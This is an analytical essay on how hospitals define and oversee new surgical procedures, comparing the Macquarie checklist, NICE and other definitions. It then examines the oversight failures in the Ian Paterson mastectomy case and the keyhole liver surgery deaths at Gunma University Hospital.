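*Getting clearer about surgical innovation* (Hutchison, Rogers and colleagues, 2015) defines innovation by newness and degree of change, which a surgeon can judge beforehand. Under this definition, an operation is innovative if its technique or device is new in any one of three ways. The table gives the paper's examples, as the Royal College of Surgeons of England reprints them in its guide.

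| | Technique | Device |
|---|---|---|
| Altogether new | The first face transplant | The first use of a laparoscope, the camera for keyhole surgery |
| New to the anatomical site | An established way of joining tissue, used in a new place | A laparoscope in a new organ or cavity |
| New to the patient group | An operation extended to children, whose results may differ | A device for people with other illnesses likely to affect the result |

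The definition makes an exception for procedures such as fixing fractures, which surgeons already do all over the body. It also leaves out operations that are new only to the hospital or the surgeon.

The Macquarie definition does not use the words "major" or "significant". According to Birchley and colleagues, the Macquarie team warned that such words are ambiguous without clear guidance. Leaving them out, however, makes the definition very wide. Its examples of innovative techniques include a "different incision position or size", whereas NICE gives a small alteration in the length or site of an incision as an example of a change that does not merit notification. Moving an incision by a centimetre could therefore count as innovation under the Macquarie definition but be too minor to notify NICE about.

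Three supplementary questions address the degree of change: whether the likely outcomes are unknown, whether the results would be publishable or suitable for other surgeons to take up, and whether the surgeon and the team need special preparation. The question about publishing is more useful than it looks, because a surgeon who hopes to write up her technique evidently thinks it different enough to interest her colleagues, even if she would hesitate to call it a major modification.

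### The checklist's questions

The Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool is a checklist of six yes-or-no questions about a planned operation:

- Has this hospital used all the techniques, instruments and devices before?
- Has this surgeon used them all before?
- Do surgeons routinely use them for this indication?
- Do they routinely use them in patients of this sex, where sex makes a difference?
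- Do they routinely use them in patients of this age, with children and elderly people particularly in mind?
- Do they routinely use them in patients who also have this patient's other illnesses?

A single "no" flags the operation, and someone should ask for details. If the hospital or the surgeon is new to part of the operation, the follow-up covers training, supervision, resources, what the patient has been told and whether anyone has experience of it elsewhere. If the patient is unusual for the operation, the follow-up is the three supplementary questions.

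The first two items cover more than the definition does, because they include established operations that are new only to the hospital or the surgeon. Blakely, Selwood and colleagues (2016), in *Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool (MSIIT)*, explain that they wanted to identify every case in which novelty might affect the patient's safety. They intended the checklist to flag procedures that may need extra support, not to settle whether a procedure is innovative.

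In other places the checklist covers less than the definition. It doesn't ask about the part of the body, although a new anatomical site is one of the definition's three kinds of newness. The surgeon in an earlier section who wanted to put an artificial graft in an unusual place might or might not be flagged under "indication". The checklist can also miss combinations. The definition counts joining two procedures, such as a mastectomy and a reconstruction, as an innovative technique, but a surgeon who has done both separately can truthfully answer that she and the hospital have used all the techniques before.

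"Routinely" is ambiguous too, since the checklist doesn't specify whether it means routine at the hospital or across the profession. If it means at the hospital, a new use becomes routine once surgeons there have done it for long enough, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes" even if nobody has checked the results.

### A pilot without published results

Blakely and colleagues planned to try the checklist at two hospitals in New South Wales, one public and one private. In the first phase, hospital managers and theatre staff would practise on invented cases and advise on who should fill in the form and when. In the second, at least two members of the surgical team would complete the checklist separately for each operation, for six weeks or 100 operations, whichever came first. The researchers would then measure how often team members agreed, compare the flagged operations with those identified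 by the hospital's existing processes, and ask staff whether the checklist had flagged too many operations or too few.

The protocol describes the design's limits. No accepted measure of surgical innovation exists, so the researchers could not check whether a flagged operation really was innovative. They did not plan to link the forms to patients' results, so the pilot could not have shown that the checklist makes surgery safer. The design might also miss changes that a surgeon made during the operation.

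The team expected to finish by December 2017. Rogers and Blakely gave a talk on the pilot in Bristol in September 2018, and a poster on usability testing, *Is this a new procedure or a variation?* (2018), appeared at a hospital congress in Brisbane the next month. No full results seem to have been published since, so it is still unknown what percentage of operations the checklist would flag, or whether a surgeon and a scrub nurse would fill it in the same way. The Royal College nevertheless printed the checklist in its 2019 guide and recommended it, in a decision tree for surgeons with a new idea, as a way to identify new procedures.

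### Rival definitions

Birchley and colleagues list six definitions of surgical innovation from the literature, and they disagree about quite basic things.

The definition associated with the IDEAL framework requires an operation to meet four conditions: it is a "new or modified surgical procedure", it differs from "currently accepted local practice", nobody has described its outcomes, and it could put the patient at risk. Lee's 2016 definition requires only one of five criteria: a different risk profile, a need for new training, a different anatomical approach, a potential for higher cost, or outcomes that nobody has yet described. Meyerson's 2013 definition counts only departures from standard practice that are "both nonvalidated and major".

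The Society of University Surgeons, a US association, published its position in *Responsible development and application of surgical innovations* (Biffl, Spain and colleagues, 2008). According to Birchley and colleagues, the statement treats spontaneous changes in response to a patient's unusual anatomy as routine variation and associates innovation with risk. In 2002, Angelique Reitsma, who later co-wrote the statement, had proposed a definition of innovation with Jonathan Moreno. It covers novel procedures, significant modifications of standard techniques, new uses or indications for established ones, and new combinations with other kinds of treatment.

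Suppose a hospital buys a stapling device that costs more than stitches and takes a day to learn, but has a long published record elsewhere. Lee's definition counts this as an innovation because of the cost and training alone, while IDEAL's does not, because other surgeons have described the outcomes. Now suppose a surgeon joins two ends of bowel slightly lower down than anyone has reported. IDEAL's definition covers this if it carries any risk. Meyerson's covers it only if the change is major, and Reitsma and Moreno's probably only if it is significant, so both rely on words that the Macquarie team wanted to avoid.

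The definitions also use different baselines. IDEAL's compares an operation with *local* practice, and Meyerson's compares it with *standard* practice. If a whole department has adopted a technique that nobody else uses, its surgeons depart from standard practice whenever they use it, even though they are following local practice.

The Royal College guide uses another definition from the IDEAL group, which describes innovations as "new techniques, modified strategies, or innovative instruments". This is hard to use as a test because "innovative instruments" relies on the term being defined.

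### Objections to the checklist

Birchley and colleagues admire the conceptual work behind the checklist but make four objections to it. One is that "new" is no clearer than "innovative". Someone could accept that an operation was new and still sensibly ask whether it was an innovation. This is a fair criticism of the definition but a weaker one of the checklist, because "Has this surgeon used this device before?" is much easier to answer than "Is this innovative?" A theatre nurse could often answer the first question from the records.

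Their next objection, which is harder to meet, is that a surgeon can make an operation look more or less new by choosing how to describe it. No operation is entirely new, because even a radical one is made up of familiar steps such as cutting and stitching. The checklist is open to this objection because it asks about "techniques" without specifying how finely to divide an operation into them. For example, a surgeon who has done keyhole surgery for years may have started placing the instruments in a different way last week, and she could describe this as either a familiar technique or a new one.

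They also object that the checklist will flag many operations that are not innovative and relies on the surgeon to identify the mistakes. The Macquarie team replies that the checklist is "deliberately broad", so that a hospital can offer support whenever a surgeon does something new. The strength of this defence depends on what happens after a flag. Macquarie University's *transforming surgical innovation* describes the measures Rogers has in mind, which include briefing the team, considering the effect on the anaesthetic, getting more explicit consent and perhaps talking to the head of department. These take little time, so a hospital can tolerate many false alarms. If each flag meant a full committee hearing, the checklist would be unworkable. Even with light measures, staff who see that most flags lead to nothing may start ticking "yes" out of habit. The pilot could have shown how serious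 this problem is.

The last objection is that the surgeons filling in the form have conflicts of interest and disagree about what innovation is. Giving the checklist to the whole theatre team might help, but Birchley and colleagues expect workplace hierarchy to give the surgeon the final word. The pilot would have reduced this pressure, because team members filled in their forms separately and the researchers did not give individual answers to the hospital. But a hospital that used the checklist routinely would need to act on the answers, and in a small team the surgeon could probably guess who had written "no".

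### Dropping the word "innovation"

Birchley and colleagues had set out to produce a working definition of their own. They gathered 220 sources on innovation, from surgery, ethics, economics, agricultural sociology and other fields, and analysed 72 of them. The sources contradicted one another on most points. Some treated innovation as a kind of research and others as separate from it. Some defined it by the surgeon's intentions, which an outsider can't observe. Others discussed whether patients, surgeons or manufacturers create the demand for it, which doesn't help a hospital decide what to review.

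They concluded that people who evaluate and regulate surgery should stop using the word "innovation". In their view, patients' safety depends on how much is known beforehand about an operation's safety and efficacy. They proposed that reviewers consider how far a change gives the operation a substantially new risk profile, how much of that profile is predictable because the components are tried and tested, and what new risks might come from combining components for the first time. The hospital would monitor any change that leaves the risk profile uncertain, whether or not the surgeon had planned it.

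The attention to combinations improves on the checklist, because a surgeon who combines two familiar operations would have to consider what effects the combination might have.

Ives and colleagues, the same four researchers with a different lead author, later added an argument about consent. "Innovation" suggests benefit as well as newness, so a patient told that an operation is innovative may think it is better than the usual one. A surgeon can use the word to mislead patients without quite lying.

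They also redefined "new" to mean that an operation is new in a particular setting to the degree that people don't know how safe and effective it is there, regardless of whether anyone has done it before. A well-studied operation could therefore be new again at a hospital with a different kind of patient. Their graded scale of newness is based on this definition.

Moura (2025), in *Transparent oversight is key to safe surgical innovation*, summarises an article in the Royal College's *Bulletin* that recommends a structured risk assessment for any change in surgical practice. The reason given is that changes in technique, devices or the choice of patients often seem minor but can alter a procedure's risks.

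### Whether a risk-based test needs the risk first

Under NICE's test, the surgeon has to guess whether her change might alter the results before anyone has studied them. The risk-based test partly avoids this because it starts with how much is known about the operation. A hospital librarian could count the studies of an operation without having any opinion on whether it is safe. A lack of evidence also counts in favour of review under this test, unlike under the hospital policies that ask whether a different result is "likely".

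But the librarian needs to know which studies count. If only studies of the exact modified operation count, almost every change has no evidence behind it, and the test flags even more changes as new than the checklist does. If studies of the original operation count, hardly any change is new. Ives and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge about each changed component, which narrows the search, but someone must still decide what is sufficient.

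Ives and colleagues would match oversight to risk, which also requires knowing the risk. But nobody can yet assess the safety of a procedure that is "completely new" in their sense. A committee could reason from similar established procedures, as some surgeons suggest, or treat unknown risks as high until somebody has data. The second policy is safer for patients, but applying it to every small change would bring back the problem of too many reviews.

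The test also still relies on the surgeon. Birchley and colleagues wanted criteria that would not depend on surgeons reporting themselves honestly, but a risk assessment begins only once somebody has told the hospital about the change. The checklist at least gives several people a form before each operation. The two approaches are probably less opposed than the dispute suggests, because a hospital could use the checklist to notice changes and a risk assessment to decide what to do about them.

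### London on telling operations apart

Both approaches rely on judging whether two operations are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to the other. In *Cutting Surgical Practices at the Joints* (2006), the philosopher Alex John London had already tried to explain how to make that judgement.

London's opponents hold what he calls surgical exceptionalism, the view that the nature of surgery justifies its light oversight. In its strongest form, the view is that every operation is a unique response to a unique patient, so all surgery is innovation and nobody can draw a line between new and standard procedures. London argues that if operations differ too much to compare, surgeons can't learn from past cases and have no grounds for calling the constant change in their methods progress. But if surgeons can compare operations well enough to improve them, researchers can compare them too,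 and the case for special treatment is much weaker.

London then sorts operations by their goals and their means. The broadest grouping, which he calls a genus, depends on the surgeon's direct goal. For breast cancer, removing the whole breast and removing only the tumour with a margin of normal tissue are different genera. Species within a genus differ in the steps that lead to the goal, so an open and a keyhole operation with the same goal are two species. Each step divides into smaller ones. A surgeon can make the same cut with a scalpel or a laser, and close the same tear with stitches or staples.

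This division could continue until every operation was unique, as the exceptionalists think it is. London limits it by counting a difference if it is likely to affect the operation's "net therapeutic advantage" for the patient, which is roughly its benefits less its side effects. Replacing transparent gloves with blue ones would not count unless somebody showed that the colour had an effect. Birchley and colleagues point out that even a change in an instrument's colour might cause someone in theatre to mistake it for another. London could accept that this seemingly trivial change would then matter because of the mistake.

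He considers practical matters, such as whether competent surgeons elsewhere can reproduce the operation reliably. A version that works well for its inventor but is much harder to teach could therefore count as different, even if the inventor's results have not changed.

London thinks that in simple cases any method a competent surgeon would recognise may be good enough. He quotes the surgeon Jonathan Meakins on groin hernias, for which surgeons have devised many operations. Meakins took this as a sign that in many situations the technique doesn't matter, however fiercely surgeons argue about it. In more complicated cases, reviewers have to specify the steps much more closely.

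London's argument also casts doubt on the reference version. He argues that people ask whether an operation is new because they assume the standard one works. If nobody has properly tested the standard operation, showing that a modified one closely resembles it proves very little. None of the tests in this section or the previous two requires anyone to check in every case whether the standard operation was properly tested. NICE can, however, look again at an established procedure when new doubts arise.

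Applying London's account still takes judgement, and he doesn't claim otherwise. Whether a difference counts depends on beliefs about cause and effect, and he regards surgeons' informal impressions as a poor source of those beliefs. A surgeon who compares her last twenty patients with the twenty before may credit her new stitch with an improvement that came from choosing healthier patients. London wants better data, but not a randomised trial for every altered step. He suggests that hospitals could use a good database to follow the results of a change in one self-contained part of an operation. He cites a database at Duke University whose predictions agreed well with three major randomised trials of coronary bypass surgery.

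### A hernia repair for teenagers

Suppose a surgeon has repaired groin hernias in adults by keyhole surgery for several years, at a hospital that does many of these operations. She now wants to offer the repair to teenagers, using a lighter mesh than her usual one. The mesh is certified for groin hernias, but neither she nor the hospital has used it. Other surgeons rarely do this operation on teenagers.

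| Test | Applied to her plan | Does it call for review? |
|---|---|---|
| NICE: a variation that "may have" a different safety or efficacy profile | The patients are still growing and the mesh is lighter, and either could change the results | Arguably yes, unless she calls it a minor alteration |
| Hospital trigger: first use by the hospital or the clinician | Both have done keyhole hernia repair before | No, unless the rule covers devices as well as procedures |
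| Hospital trigger: major modification | The steps of the operation stay the same | Probably not |
| Hospital trigger: different indication | The condition is the same but the patients are younger | Only if "indication" includes the patient group |
| Macquarie checklist | "No" for the hospital and the surgeon, because of the mesh, and "no" for the patient's age | Yes |
| Risk-based test of Ives and colleagues | "Somewhat new" if too little is known about the mesh or about patients of this age | Yes, but perhaps only registration and reporting |

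If she keeps her usual mesh, the checklist still flags the operation because of the patient's age, but the first-use trigger clearly doesn't apply. If she uses the lighter mesh only in adults, the checklist flags just the first operation, because by the second both she and the hospital have used the mesh before. The question about age is better in this respect than a trigger that applies only once, because the answer stays "no" until the operation becomes routine in teenagers.

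The result of the risk-based test depends largely on what a literature search finds. If there are good studies of the lighter mesh in adults and of keyhole repair with ordinary mesh in teenagers, each component has evidence behind it, and a committee could reasonably call the plan low-risk. Birchley and colleagues would still want someone to consider the combination, since a mesh strong enough for adults may behave differently in a growing body.

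The goal and main steps are unchanged, so under London's scheme she is doing the same kind of operation, unless the lighter mesh is likely to affect the result. Operating on teenagers doesn't make it a different kind either, since he classifies operations by their goals and means. But he also holds that an operation's effects depend on the patient as well as the plan, so her good results in adults are only indirect evidence of how teenagers will do. If the checklist led her head of department to ask what outcomes she expected, she could answer confidently for a man of 50, but for a boy of 14, whose repair may have to last 70 years, she would have to say how much of her experience with adults she thought still applied.

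## Ian Paterson's cleavage-sparing mastectomy

Most of the tests described so far depend on somebody recognising a change and reporting it to the hospital. Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon in the English West Midlands, altered a standard cancer operation for years while calling it by its ordinary name. The fullest account of what his colleagues knew is the lawyer Sir Ian Kennedy's *Review of the Response of Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust* (2013), which Paterson's NHS employer commissioned and published. *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Issues raised by Paterson* (2020), which the government commissioned from a team under Bishop Graham James, also covers the private hospitals where Paterson worked.

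### What the operation left behind

A mastectomy removes the breast tissue and leaves a flat chest wall, although even a careful surgeon may miss a little tissue. The main alternative is a local excision, which removes the tumour and a margin of healthy tissue but leaves the rest of the breast. If the tumour turns out to reach the edge of the removed tissue, the surgeon may operate again to take a further slice, called a shave, whereas a mastectomy should leave nothing to shave.

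In some of his mastectomies, Paterson left tissue on the chest so that the patient would keep a cleavage. One of the hospital's oncologists told Kennedy that some women had enough breast tissue after a mastectomy to have a mammogram. In 2011 another specialist found about 400 grams of tissue on one side of a patient's chest, after Paterson had already operated a second time to remove the tissue he had left.

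Clinicians gave Kennedy estimates of the risk. After a complete mastectomy for a small tumour that has not reached the lymph nodes, the chance of the cancer returning is 5% or less, and the woman doesn't need radiotherapy. If the surgeon leaves breast tissue behind, the chance of cancer in that tissue is 30–40% over ten years. About one in four women whose cancer returns locally die of the recurrence. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of death from local recurrence of about 1% after a complete mastectomy and 7.5–10% after an incomplete one. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from general experience of breast cancer, not from following Paterson's patients.

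The name of the operation also affected later treatment, because doctors decide whether a woman needs radiotherapy partly by which operation she has had. A patient recorded as having had a mastectomy might miss radiotherapy that she would have had after a local excision. The oncologists who noticed the leftover tissue sent some women back for more surgery and treated others as if they had not had a mastectomy.

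Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust later told patients that it could not say definitively whether the operation put them at greater risk, because nobody had published data on it. Kennedy thought leaving tissue behind necessarily increased the risk. These positions are compatible, since doctors can know that a risk has gone up without being able to measure by how much, but the trust spent years looking for that measurement.

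### What colleagues noticed

Paterson joined Solihull Hospital in 1998. His previous employer, Good Hope Hospital, had suspended him in 1996 after he exposed a patient to harm during an operation, and then supervised his keyhole surgery for a time.

By 2002 or 2003, two oncologists, Andrew Stockdale and his colleague Dr Fernando, were seeing women who still had obvious breast tissue after a mastectomy. They raised individual cases at the meetings where surgeons, oncologists and other specialists discussed patients' treatment. Each time, Fernando recalled, Paterson assured them that he had removed all the breast tissue and left only a little skin and cleavage for appearance. When the breast care nurses asked, he told them the remaining tissue was fat.

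Stockdale then audited 100 consecutive patients referred to him from January 2003. Paterson had done about 90% of the surgery. The audit included 41 mastectomies, and some of the women had apparently had more than one mastectomy. Stockdale told Kennedy that a breast surgeon shown the data would have seen within about half an hour that something was wrong.

The trust gave the job to its own lead cancer clinician, Mark Wake. His handwritten note of a December 2003 meeting records Fernando describing "a unique form of mastectomy unique to IP". Wake's report the next month dealt mainly with how badly the team worked together. It mentioned a view that "relatively conservative" operations might not remove everything they should, but made no recommendation about this. Kennedy concluded, on balance, that the passage referred at least partly to incomplete mastectomies, but Mr Gannon, the medical director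 who received the report, took it to mean local excisions.

Wake did recommend an audit of how often tumours reached the edge of the removed tissue, but nobody carried it out. According to one pathologist, the pathologists and the clinicians each thought the other group was doing it. The trust arranged four away days to improve relations in the team, and Paterson carried on operating as before. The oncologists did not see Wake's report until the trust rediscovered it in December 2012.

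Outside inspectors came closer to finding the problem but had no enforcement powers. Gill Lawrence, who led the regional quality visits to the breast screening service, told Kennedy that the records showed women having breast-conserving surgery, or a second mastectomy, after a mastectomy. Her team asked for audits in 2004 and found in April 2007 that the trust hadn't done them. In its 2007 report, her team nevertheless congratulated the surgeons on their excellent results. A separate peer review in 2005 had found that the breast team "works well together".

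The trust acted only after another breast surgeon had examined the patients. Until 2007, no other surgeon saw Paterson's patients at their clinic appointments. That year the hospital appointed a new surgeon, Mr Ingle, and reorganised the clinics so that surgeons saw one another's patients. Ingle found leftover breast tissue, and in some women the cancer had come back in it. He and the oncologists complained in writing, and the trust brought in Colm Hennessy, a breast surgeon from the north-east of England. Hennessy did much of his reading of the case notes on two Saturdays and gave the trust interim findings in early December.

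The most important recommendation from the 2007 investigations was that Paterson should immediately stop doing cleavage-sparing mastectomies and shaves after mastectomy. He agreed at the end of December but did not always comply, and he kept operating until the trust excluded him in 2011. *Lawyers secure justice for Paterson victims*, by Irwin Mitchell, a firm representing patients, describes a settlement with a woman who had the operation in 2010. The trust told one of his two private hospitals about the technique in December 2007 but did not tell the other until May 2008, according to Verita's *Executive summary and recommendations*, a review that the hospitals' owner commissioned.

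### How patients and records described it

"Cleavage-sparing mastectomy" was not a recognised term in breast surgery, and the rest of the team didn't use it. Kennedy saw it in only one patient's notes, in a letter Paterson wrote to her GP in August 2007. The hospital always recorded the operation as a mastectomy.

Patients signed consent forms for a mastectomy. Some also heard from Paterson or a nurse that he liked to leave a little flesh or fat, and one woman's colleague called it "his signature operation". But patients had no reason to think this was unusual. One patient's husband told Kennedy they had assumed it was just how the surgeon worked. Another woman had chosen a mastectomy over removal of the lump because she wanted the whole breast gone. When the nurses told her she wouldn't be completely flat, she presumed this was normal.

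Kennedy considered such consent invalid because the women knew roughly what Paterson would do, but not that the variation was unrecognised or what it might mean for them. Hospital consent policies often require surgeons to tell patients that a procedure is new, but this doesn't help a patient whose surgeon doesn't classify the procedure as new.

The records also made it very hard to find the patients afterwards. The trust first tried to recall only those at greatest risk. It began with 12 women, and three independent experts advised that notes and photographs could not identify the others. Managers consulted Paterson about which patients had had the operation, although he denied that it carried any extra risk. Immediate breast reconstruction could also hide any breast tissue he had left behind. Soon after taking over at the end of 2010, new managers decided to recall all his breast cancer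 patients, and the trust completed the recall by early 2012.

For the same reason, nobody knows how many women had a cleavage-sparing mastectomy. The trust did not even know how many patients Paterson had operated on across his NHS and private work. Newspapers, including the Jersey Evening Post, give a figure of more than 1,000 breast cancer patients, but that figure covers "unnecessary and unapproved procedures" generally. The Paterson Inquiry refers to the thousands of people he treated, and took evidence from 211 patients or their relatives.

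### Why no trigger applied

Kennedy describes appraisals, an internal inquiry and several inspections in the years before the 2007 investigations, but no application to a new-procedures committee. English hospitals have had to approve such procedures since November 2003, according to the North Midlands policy described earlier. Stockdale raised his concerns at his own appraisal that same month. By then Paterson had been leaving tissue behind since at least the spring, so even a hospital that adopted the rule promptly would have missed his first use of the technique.

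Paterson's operation would not have met a first-use trigger, because it was called a mastectomy and both he and the hospital had done mastectomies before. A trigger for major modifications would have required him to say that he had modified something, and he maintained that he was removing all the breast tissue. He could have given the same answer to NICE's question about whether a variation may have a different safety profile.

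The Macquarie checklist might not have flagged Paterson's operations even if the theatre team had filled it in. Stopping a mastectomy early involves no new techniques, instruments or devices, and the patients and the disease were the usual ones for the operation. An honest nurse could therefore have answered "yes" to every question. Checklists of what is new in an operation are bad at detecting that the surgeon has left part of it out.

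Monitoring of results had the same weakness. Kennedy points out that everyone assumed there was only one form of mastectomy, so there was no benchmark for how complete one should be and no data on completeness to report to the trust's board. Very few women die from breast surgery itself, so death rates would not have revealed the problem either. Recurrences eventually would have, but Fernando realised in 2004 that they might take years to appear.

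This modification was unusually easy to recognise. A standard mastectomy leaves a flat chest, as the nurses had learned in training, whereas surgeons can disagree about whether using a robot makes an operation different. Under Alex London's scheme, the two operations would also count as different, because their goals differ. A hospital could have found the change without deciding what counts as "major" by asking someone other than the surgeon to compare the results with the standard description.

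### The inquests

The coroner's inquests into patients' deaths may show how much harm the operation did. According to 2 Hare Court (2025), the chambers of two barristers who represent Stockdale, before the coroner opened an inquest, a panel of surgeons and oncologists examined the patient's records and asked whether a failing in the patient's care had, on the balance of probabilities, contributed more than minimally to the death. At one stage the panel had reviewed 417 deaths. Hearings began in October 2024 on 62 of Paterson's former patients, and the coroner opened two more inquests in June 2025, according to Diss Express' *Further two inquests into deaths of rogue breast surgeon's ex-patients opened*.

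The coroner then paused the hearings to take expert evidence on causation, partly because of a dispute over how far medical research supported the panel's views. The inquests were still in progress on 30 March 2026, when Church Court Chambers' *Caroline Skeet and Emma Richards instructed in Ian Paterson inquests* (2026) announced the appointment of two junior counsel.

Few findings have been reported. The coroner found that one patient, Christine Gould, had died of natural causes from breast cancer, and The Independent reports an expert's evidence that another surgeon had probably done her mastectomy. BBC's *Coroner rejects Paterson's opioid claim* reports that the coroner rejected Paterson's suggestion that a second patient, Elaine Morris, had died of an opioid overdose. An expert testified that a treatment delay of more than 40 weeks had probably hastened the death of a third patient, Jenny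 Lloyd-Faux, but that evidence concerns a late diagnosis. None of this attributes a death to the cleavage-sparing operation.

Paterson still does not accept that he left breast tissue behind on purpose. *‘Crazy’ to leave breast tissue behind in mastectomy, disgraced surgeon tells inquest* (Wareham, 2024) reports that he said doing so would be "crazy" at the inquest of Elaine Turbill, whose cancer returned after he performed a mastectomy on her in 2005.

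### Misconduct or a gap in the rules

In April 2017 a court convicted Paterson of 17 counts of wounding with intent and three of unlawful wounding. He is serving a 20-year sentence. Hospitals can still learn from the case about defining new procedures, although a surgeon willing to wound his patients would presumably lie on any form.

Paterson was convicted for performing unnecessary operations on ten private patients, nine women and a man. The convictions did not concern the cleavage-sparing mastectomy, which was an incomplete operation on women who often did need surgery. The verdicts are a good reason to distrust Paterson's word, but they don't settle whether a better rule would have exposed what he was doing at Solihull.

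Both reports still give considerable support to the misconduct reading. The Paterson Inquiry concluded that healthcare "does not lack regulation or regulators" and that Paterson and others had ignored existing rules. Kennedy blamed weak leadership, a culture in which staff were afraid to speak, and managers who valued a surgeon who helped them meet waiting-time targets. He also thought the lack of valid consent was reason enough to stop Paterson years earlier, without any data on recurrence. If he was right, the trust could have stopped Paterson by enforcing the consent rule it already had.

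Kennedy also allows that Paterson may sometimes have left tissue behind by mistake. A pathologist thought he was working too quickly, and an expert who later watched him operate wrote that his surgery needed to be less rushed. A mistake isn't a modification in the sense used here, because nobody planned it. Both kinds of operation were recorded as mastectomies, so it is probably impossible to tell what proportion were deliberate.

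But Paterson hid the change much less than "concealed" suggests. He told patients, nurses and oncologists that he left some cleavage. Junior colleagues told the Paterson Inquiry that his unusual practice was well known, and the Inquiry describes him as "hiding in plain sight". Many people could have called the operation unrecognised, and classification is a large part of why they did not, or were not heard.

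The oncologists complained, but they worked for another trust and weren't surgeons, so managers could treat their complaint as a disagreement about surgical technique. Kennedy thinks they should have gone to the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors. The pathologists, both recently appointed, raised a case with managers, were told not to worry and said nothing more for several years. Mr Bala, the other breast surgeon, had reservations about Paterson's surgery and responded by keeping his own patients under his care.

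In 2007, the clinical director for surgery, Mr Budhoo, was astonished to learn that a mastectomy patient was having a mammogram, because to him a mastectomy meant a flat chest. He asked Wake about the earlier inquiry. Budhoo recalled Wake replying that it had found no problem and that the clinician should decide whether enough tissue had been removed. Wake declined to speak to Kennedy, so we have only Budhoo's account of the conversation. If it is accurate, Wake was treating an incomplete mastectomy as routine variation.

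Correct classification did not lead to prompt action either. After 2007 the trust's managers accepted that the procedure was unrecognised, but they thought it was not clearly harmful and waited to recall most of the patients while they looked for data. Under the risk-based test of Ives and colleagues, the lack of data would have been a reason for more oversight.

The case is therefore weak evidence that hospitals need a more precise definition of a new procedure, but much stronger evidence against letting the surgeon alone say whether an operation has changed. When one woman went to her GP's surgery to have her stitches out, the nurse asked her, "Are they calling this a mastectomy?" Two weeks later the woman asked Paterson the same question in front of a breast care nurse, and he said it was.

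## Liver surgery at Gunma University Hospital and Japan's legal definition

Unlike Paterson's hospital, liver surgeons in Japan had an outside marker of when an operation was no longer the established one, because public health insurance paid for some keyhole liver operations and not for others. At Gunma University Hospital, surgeons performed operations outside that coverage without any ethics review. Eight patients of one surgeon died after keyhole liver surgery there between 2010 and 2014, and the government responded with a legal definition of a new procedure.

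### Small and large liver resections

Surgeons divide the liver into eight segments, grouped into sections and into a right and a left half. In a partial resection, the surgeon cuts out a tumour with a margin of the liver around it. A left lateral sectionectomy removes the two segments at the thin left end of the liver. Larger resections remove other whole sections or half the liver, so the surgeon has to cut through bigger blood vessels and the patient is left with much less liver.

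The Japanese Society of Hepato-Biliary-Pancreatic Surgery uses roughly the same threshold. *Surgical outcomes of 118 complex laparoscopic liver resections*, by Hasegawa, Nitta and colleagues, reports that the society calls a liver resection "highly difficult" if the surgeon removes a whole anatomical segment, or at least one section other than the left lateral section.

Keyhole liver surgery began with the easier operations. *Evolution and revolution of laparoscopic liver resection in Japan* describes a Tokyo centre that did its first keyhole partial resection in 1993 and its first left lateral sectionectomy a year later. At first, surgeons chose patients with tumours in the lower or left part of the liver that were smaller than 4 cm, or smaller than 6 cm if they hung on a stalk. After 2000, they began to combine keyhole instruments with a hand inside the abdomen or a short open incision,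 and accepted more patients.

Public insurance began to pay for keyhole liver resection in April 2010, but only for partial resections and left lateral sectionectomies. Many surgeons performed larger operations before insurance covered them in 2016. Takahashi, Katagiri and colleagues (2017), in *Laparoscopic Hepatectomy*, collected 2,962 keyhole liver resections that Japanese hospitals had performed by August 2011. In 234 of them (8%), the surgeon had removed half the liver. Gunma was therefore not unusual in attempting the larger operations.

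### Eight deaths

Gunma's surgeons began keyhole liver resection in December 2010, eight months after the insurance change. In November 2014 the hospital announced that eight of the 92 patients who had the operation by June of that year had died within about 100 days of surgery (*Eight dead after laparoscopic liver operations*, The Japan Times, 2014). All eight were in their 60s to 80s. The hospital thought they had probably died of liver failure or infection, but did not yet know whether the operations were to blame.

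From 2011 to 2013, 8.70% of Gunma's keyhole liver surgery patients died, compared with 2.27% nationally (The Japan Times, *Laparoscopy death rate at Gunma hospital quadruple nationwide average*, 2015). At the national rate, about two of the 92 patients would have died. But the national average includes many small resections, so it may be the wrong comparison for a surgeon who did many large ones. In a survey of 212 institutions, one in ten patients died within 90 days of "highly technical" keyhole liver surgery (The Japan Times, *Survey finds high death rate after complex liver surgery*, 2015). That category may be narrower than the operations that insurance didn't cover, but the figure suggests that some of Gunma's excess deaths were due to the type of operation.

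There is also good evidence against the surgeon himself. The Japan Times' *Probing Gunma patient deaths* (2014) reported that he skipped some of the liver tests patients needed before surgery. Several of his patients also died after open surgery. In a list of corrections to its medical evaluation (2016), Gunma University attributed eight of nine early deaths after surgery to operations he performed. The Japan Surgical Society later widened its inquiry to 64 patients who died after surgery at the hospital over eight years, although the hospital's accident investigation committee (2015) stressed that not all of these cases involved a problem.

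In at least one case, the surgeon switched from a smaller resection to a larger one during the operation. *Case II-36* (2016), a summary that Gunma University published with the year and the patient's age and sex blacked out, describes a patient with a liver tumour up to 9 cm across, more than twice the early limit for most tumours. The plan was to remove segments 7 and 8 by keyhole surgery. Part of the tumour lay near the middle hepatic vein, so the surgeon removed the vein and the whole right half of the liver to be sure of removing the tumour, still by keyhole surgery. The operation lasted 7 hours 42 minutes. The patient lost 810 mL of blood through a drain before reaching intensive care, and the entry for autopsy reads "none".

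### A line that nobody enforced

The surgeon did not seek ethics review for the larger operations. In *Probing Gunma patient deaths*, the newspaper said that all the operations were of a type that needed this review. *On the Status of Gunma University Hospital as an Advanced Hospital* (2015), by the medical subcommittee of Japan's Social Security Council, which advises the health minister, reported that the hospital's first inquiry had classed the uninsured operations as clinical research that should have gone to the ethics committee. The subcommittee found that nobody had submitted them. It also found that the university had a procedure for applying to use its own funds, but nobody handling these applications checked whether an operation needed ethics review.

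A second committee, which the university set up to recommend reforms, described the failure differently. It noted in its final recommendations (2016) that the hospital had no system for reviewing uninsured keyhole liver resections that the doctor did not consider research. Both accounts can be true, because the duty to seek review existed but in practice applied only if the surgeon classified his own work as research. The hospital could have relied on the insurance list instead of his judgement, since any clerk could have checked whether an operation was on it, but it never did.

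The hospital's monitoring also failed. The head of the surgeon's department knew of the individual deaths, but for seven of the eight, the subcommittee found no record of a meeting to discuss the death. Nobody filed an incident report. The hospital's director and its head of patient safety learned of the series of deaths only after a case at another hospital prompted them to look. The reform committee found that nurses and intensive care staff had noticed problems with the department's care after surgery but had no office to report them to. A second surgical department employed specialists in the same field, but by custom neither department interfered with the other.

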